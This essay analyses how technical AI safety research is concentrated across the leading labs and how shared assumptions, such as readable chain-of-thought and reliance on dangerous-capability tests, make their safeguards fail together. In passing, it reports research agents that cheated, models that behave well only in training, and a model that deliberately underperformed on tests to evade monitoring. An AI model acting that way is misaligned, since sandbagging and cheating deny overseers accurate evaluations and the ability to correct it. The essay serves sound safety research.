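Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* gives a similar picture. Its partial lists of each lab's output have 21 entries for Anthropic (39% of the 54 in total), 14 for Google DeepMind, 13 for OpenAI and 6 for Meta. Arb Research used only public information and acknowledges that it mostly captured work that is easy to write a paper about, so the review would miss much of the same research that the institute missed.

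The removal test is too pessimistic because it counts a lab's research as lost when the lab stops, even though researchers can continue elsewhere. Jan Leike, for example, joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI in 2024. But researchers who move can't take the old lab's models, code and chips, so some projects would have to start again.

Interpretability would suffer most if Anthropic stopped its safety research. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers in one passage of their survey but give the total as 19 elsewhere, so its share was between 63% and 71%. The true share was probably lower, because the survey seems to omit a good deal of Google DeepMind's work. Google DeepMind and OpenAI could continue interpretability research, but neither puts as much effort into tracing the steps of a large model's computation as Anthropic does.

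If Google DeepMind stopped doing safety research, debate would probably be the method most at risk, since it is one of the lab's main approaches to scalable oversight. If OpenAI stopped, research on models with sparse weights would lose its main sponsor. Chain-of-thought monitoring depends less on any one lab because all three study it.

Labs would be more likely to take over a project that another lab had dropped if it had commercial value. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favor human feedback methods that improve products soon over speculative ones such as debate. They also pointed out that a model trained not to seek power might be less useful, since an AI that manages a supply chain, for example, has to plan and pursue goals persistently. Research on ordinary human feedback would therefore continue if any one lab stopped doing it, but less profitable work might not.

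### Why shared weaknesses matter

Suppose two safety methods each have a 20% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so the chance that at least one works is 36%. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works is 20%, the same as with a single method.

Real methods usually fall between these extremes because they share some assumptions but not others. Suppose two methods both need models to reason in readable text, and there is a 50% chance that future models will. If they do, each method has an independent 40% chance of working. If they don't, neither method works. Each method still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), or 32%.

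| How the methods are related | Chance that at least one of two works | Chance that at least one of ten works |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36% | 89% |
| All need an assumption with a 50% chance of being true | 32% | Just under 50% |
| All succeed or fail together | 20% | 20% |

The shared assumption makes little difference with two methods but a large difference with ten, because the chance of success can't rise above 50% however many methods depend on it. A long list of research projects can therefore give a false impression of safety if most of them depend on the same assumption.

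The same reasoning applies to safeguards that a lab uses together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, any one of which is enough to prevent a disaster. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail in 10% of cases, and the risk of disaster is the same as with a single safeguard.

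Dung and Mai compared the conditions under which seven alignment methods could fail. Three that fit easily into current training shared almost all their weaknesses: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a version in which an AI gives the feedback, and weak-to-strong supervision. All three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities, and rely on answers being easier to judge than to produce. Six of the seven methods could also fail if a model learned to behave well in training but not elsewhere.

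Dung and Mai call these theoretical judgements exploratory, and they left out monitoring and safety tests, which make up much of what the labs do. But their advice to favour methods with unusual weaknesses follows from how failure risks combine. If a lab's main safeguard fails 20% of the time, adding a second that always fails when the first does leaves the risk at 20%. Even a safeguard that fails half the time would cut the risk to 10% if it failed independently of the first.

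### Assumptions the labs share

The three leading labs use a wide range of methods, but many of them depend on the same few assumptions. One is that models will keep reasoning in text that people can read. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents reads this text, and Google DeepMind's safety framework mentions chain-of-thought monitoring as a possible safeguard for risky internal uses, according to the Future of Life Institute. At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues relied partly on such text to catch research agents that cheated.

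*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* warns that new training methods or model designs could make the chain of thought less useful for monitoring. If such a change also made models more capable, competitors would have a strong reason to copy it. Monitors at all three labs could then get worse at about the same time, even though separate teams built them. Interpretability offers some protection, because a linear probe reads activations and doesn't need the model to write anything down.

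The labs also expect AI systems to help align their successors. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment*, an online essay, calls this "alignment bootstrapping" and describes it as central to the plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the essay, separate plans by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and Apollo Research include the same idea. OpenAI lists automated alignment among its projects, and Google DeepMind has a team for it, according to the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. The essay also expresses doubt that companies will spend enough on this work once AI can do it, and competition could make all of them cut it at once.

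Automated research could make the field less diverse. Human researchers have different training and make partly different mistakes, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that agents that share weights and training data are more likely to make the same ones. If a hundred agents all overlook the same sign of deception, their hundred studies provide little more evidence than one. A lab that combined those studies to judge whether a model was safe could become far too confident, and the volume of research would make the shared error hard to find.

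Agents also need a score to optimize. Chen and colleagues note that some alignment failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too mild in weaker models to measure. Automated research at all three labs could therefore neglect such failures, even if each lab used a different model.

The labs also all assume that tests will reveal a dangerous model. AISafety.info's *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) finds that all three labs' safety frameworks take the same basic approach, in which each company promises to test its models for dangerous capabilities during development and to add safeguards if it finds any. A model that deliberately did badly in tests could get past all three frameworks. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra can deliberately do badly without being detected when told to evade monitoring.

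### What makes the labs alike

Staff often carry ideas from one lab to another. An analysis by the investment firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). The 2025 figures cover engineers in general, so the ratios for safety researchers may be quite different.

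Safety researchers also move between organizations. Scott Emmons, first author of Google DeepMind's study of when models have to reveal their reasoning, now works at Anthropic. Tomek Korbak was at the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research when they led the joint paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, and both later joined OpenAI.

Some research plans have also moved between labs. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018, and Google DeepMind is testing the method. Amodei now runs Anthropic, and Irving has since worked at the UK AI Security Institute. Leike helped plan OpenAI's automated alignment researcher before moving to Anthropic, whose recent study of automated researchers cites his 2023 work with Ilya Sutskever (Anthropic).

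Training programmes also encourage similar research. MATS has had 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors over four years. The mentors come from all three leading labs, government institutes and nonprofits. More than 200 of the fellows who graduated before 2025 work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other safety organisations. These figures come from the programme's own advertisements.

The programme includes a joint stream named after Anthropic and OpenAI, in which mentors often supervise projects together. Dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations pitch projects to the fellows, but all 13 mentors listed in MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* work at Anthropic. Four of them previously worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Fellows in the stream may therefore pick up Anthropic's research interests more than OpenAI's.

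This training also produces some work that differs from the labs' own. About 10% of alumni have co-founded safety organisations, including Apollo Research, which now assesses OpenAI's models. But many of the founders learned from the same mentors as the people whose models they assess.

Joint papers make cooperation easier and can spread good methods quickly. The paper by Korbak and colleagues had 41 authors, 18 of them from outside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including six from the UK AI Security Institute. Its wide support is good evidence that experts value readable reasoning. However, many of its authors have worked together or read the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had each reached the conclusion independently.

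### What keeps them apart

Secrecy makes it harder for labs to copy each other. Labs have commercial reasons for it, and Delaney and colleagues mention that sharing some techniques with foreign governments could also affect national security. They consider interpretability research fairly safe to publish, but think labs have more reason to keep defences against attackers secret. Outsiders can therefore easily notice when labs share an interpretability method, but three labs could have the same weakness in their misuse filters without anyone knowing.

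Employment contracts also slow the exchange. Google DeepMind has reportedly barred some AI researchers from joining competitors for six to 12 months while continuing to pay them (Nolan). This protects its secrets and may give a new approach time to develop separately, but it also keeps experienced researchers idle, which is a loss in a small field.

The labs' models differ as well. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, for example, gave weaker results when Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tried it on an Alibaba model. Such differences make results harder to transfer, but they also mean a method that fails on one lab's model may work on another's.

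In interpretability, research taste probably matters more than any of these. Delaney and colleagues suspected that Anthropic's strong interest in the subject came from its history and values rather than from incentives shared by every lab. Anthropic still tries to understand whole computations, while Google DeepMind prefers projects it can test on a practical task within weeks. They have made these different choices even though both have read the same evidence about SAEs.

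### The case for concentration

Some research needs a lot of people, chips and engineering in one place, as Gemma Scope and circuit tracing did. Ten teams with a tenth of the budget each might not have finished either project.

The same is true of methods. If a lab could raise one method's chance of success from 20% to 40% by putting everyone on it, that would be better than funding two independent methods with a 20% chance each, which would give a 36% chance that at least one works. If the extra staff raised the chance only to 30%, funding both would be better. Nobody can estimate these chances precisely, but the example shows why spreading money as widely as possible isn't always right.

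Concentration also gives researchers early access to the models they want to make safe. Chen and colleagues could test whether Claude Sonnet 5 was able to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 because Anthropic had both models. An outside team would have had to wait for the finished model, from which Anthropic's training had removed many of the faults.

A lab can also quickly use a method that works. Google DeepMind's research on linear probes informed misuse detection in Gemini, and OpenAI runs its chain-of-thought monitor on its own coding agents. The lab's researchers learn about practical problems, such as cost and false alarms, that might be left out of a paper. But the lab will use a method only if its managers want it, so the research is vulnerable to a change in their priorities.

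### The case for spreading it

A lab can drop a line of safety research when its priorities change. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team ten months into a four-year plan, but work on weak-to-strong supervision and automated alignment has continued at Anthropic. If OpenAI had been the only lab interested, much more of the plan might have ended with the team.

Several labs can also check each other's results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that this is especially important in alignment because researchers need to know about the worst case. Ordinary AI research rewards good average scores and gives people little reason to publish failures. A model that behaves well 99.9% of the time would get a very good average score, but the other 0.1% could include a disaster. The paper therefore recommends that several teams try to break a safety result before anyone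 relies on it.

Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models for alignment in a pilot exercise. A competitor has less reason than the developer to design an easy test. But labs with the same blind spots could still miss the same problem, so these checks are more useful when the two teams think differently.

#### How Google DeepMind tested SAEs

Google DeepMind's experiment with SAEs is one of the clearest examples of a lab testing a method that its competitors also favoured. Nanda recalls that his team spent most of 2024 on SAEs but learned little in the first half of the year, when it mainly tried to improve measures such as reconstruction accuracy. It learned much more once it started testing SAEs on practical tasks.

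The negative result is more convincing because the team had invested heavily in SAEs and had reason to hope for a better one. By publishing the experiment, the team also gave Anthropic and OpenAI evidence that could save them from repeating it.

Sam Marks of Anthropic publicly disputed what the experiment showed, and three months later OpenAI used SAEs in its study of emergent misalignment. If Google DeepMind had been the only lab with the resources to train large SAEs, its decision might have ended such work too early.

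The decision also made interpretability research more diverse. In 2024, all three labs relied on variations of the same technique, but by the end of 2025 each had its own approach. If they had shared the 2024 technique for longer, having three labs fund the research would have given much less protection against failure than three independent approaches.

### What outside researchers add

The removal test overstates how much safety research depends on the labs, because it leaves out people who work elsewhere. A version of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* that includes OpenAI estimates that 620 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, with only 30 of them at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Those two counts seem low, even allowing for the wider definition Glass.ai used in its much larger count for four labs. The labs' share of the field is uncertain, but a large part of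 the work clearly happens outside them.

Outsiders have introduced methods that the labs later adopted. Delaney and colleagues found that academics and nonprofits were already exploring AI control and the risks of AI systems interacting when the three labs had published no qualifying papers on either. AI control, which researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research helped develop, is now a regular topic in the labs' mentoring. Anthropic has also studied how teams of agents behave.

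Universities are well suited to interpretability research, because researchers can improve many techniques on small models and the results are easy to publish. Universities can also take risks on ideas that have little commercial value. Delaney and colleagues recommend that funders support some projects that will probably fail but would be very useful if they worked.

Governments and nonprofits are particularly useful for safety testing. A company that designs its own tests has a reason to make them easy to pass, and an outside tester paid by the company may be lenient to keep its client. The UK AI Security Institute develops tests and runs them on leading labs' models with public money, so it doesn't depend on the labs for income, though it still depends on them for access.

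#### The limits of outside access

An ordinary user can send prompts to a closed model and read its answers. The Future of Life Institute lists several kinds of deeper access that outsiders often lack, including being able to use versions without safeguards, use unreleased models, and train frontier models further. Anthropic and OpenAI reserve deeper access for a few partners.

Without such access, outsiders can't examine Claude's activations, find out when in training a fault appeared, or try a new alignment method on OpenAI's strongest model. They can do similar work on DeepSeek's open models, but the results may not carry over to the closed ones. With access to Claude, Nanda could have checked whether his experiments with the lens failed because of the Qwen model or because of his team's mistakes.

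Money is another obstacle, even for research that needs only ordinary access. Anthropic usually gives outside safety researchers $1,000 in credits. Chen and colleagues used agents that cost about $4 an hour each, so running five for 48 hours would cost about $960. The credits would therefore pay for roughly one full attempt at one fault, but not for the chips to train the corrected models. Anthropic studied ten faults and repeated some of the runs.

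Outsiders may be able to contribute most where the labs have little reason to compete. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects should pursue approaches such as "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It would probably be less capable than ordinary models for some time, so a company that built it could fall behind. A public project could accept that disadvantage. If it trained its own models, it wouldn't need access to a lab's, but it would need far more computing power than most universities have.
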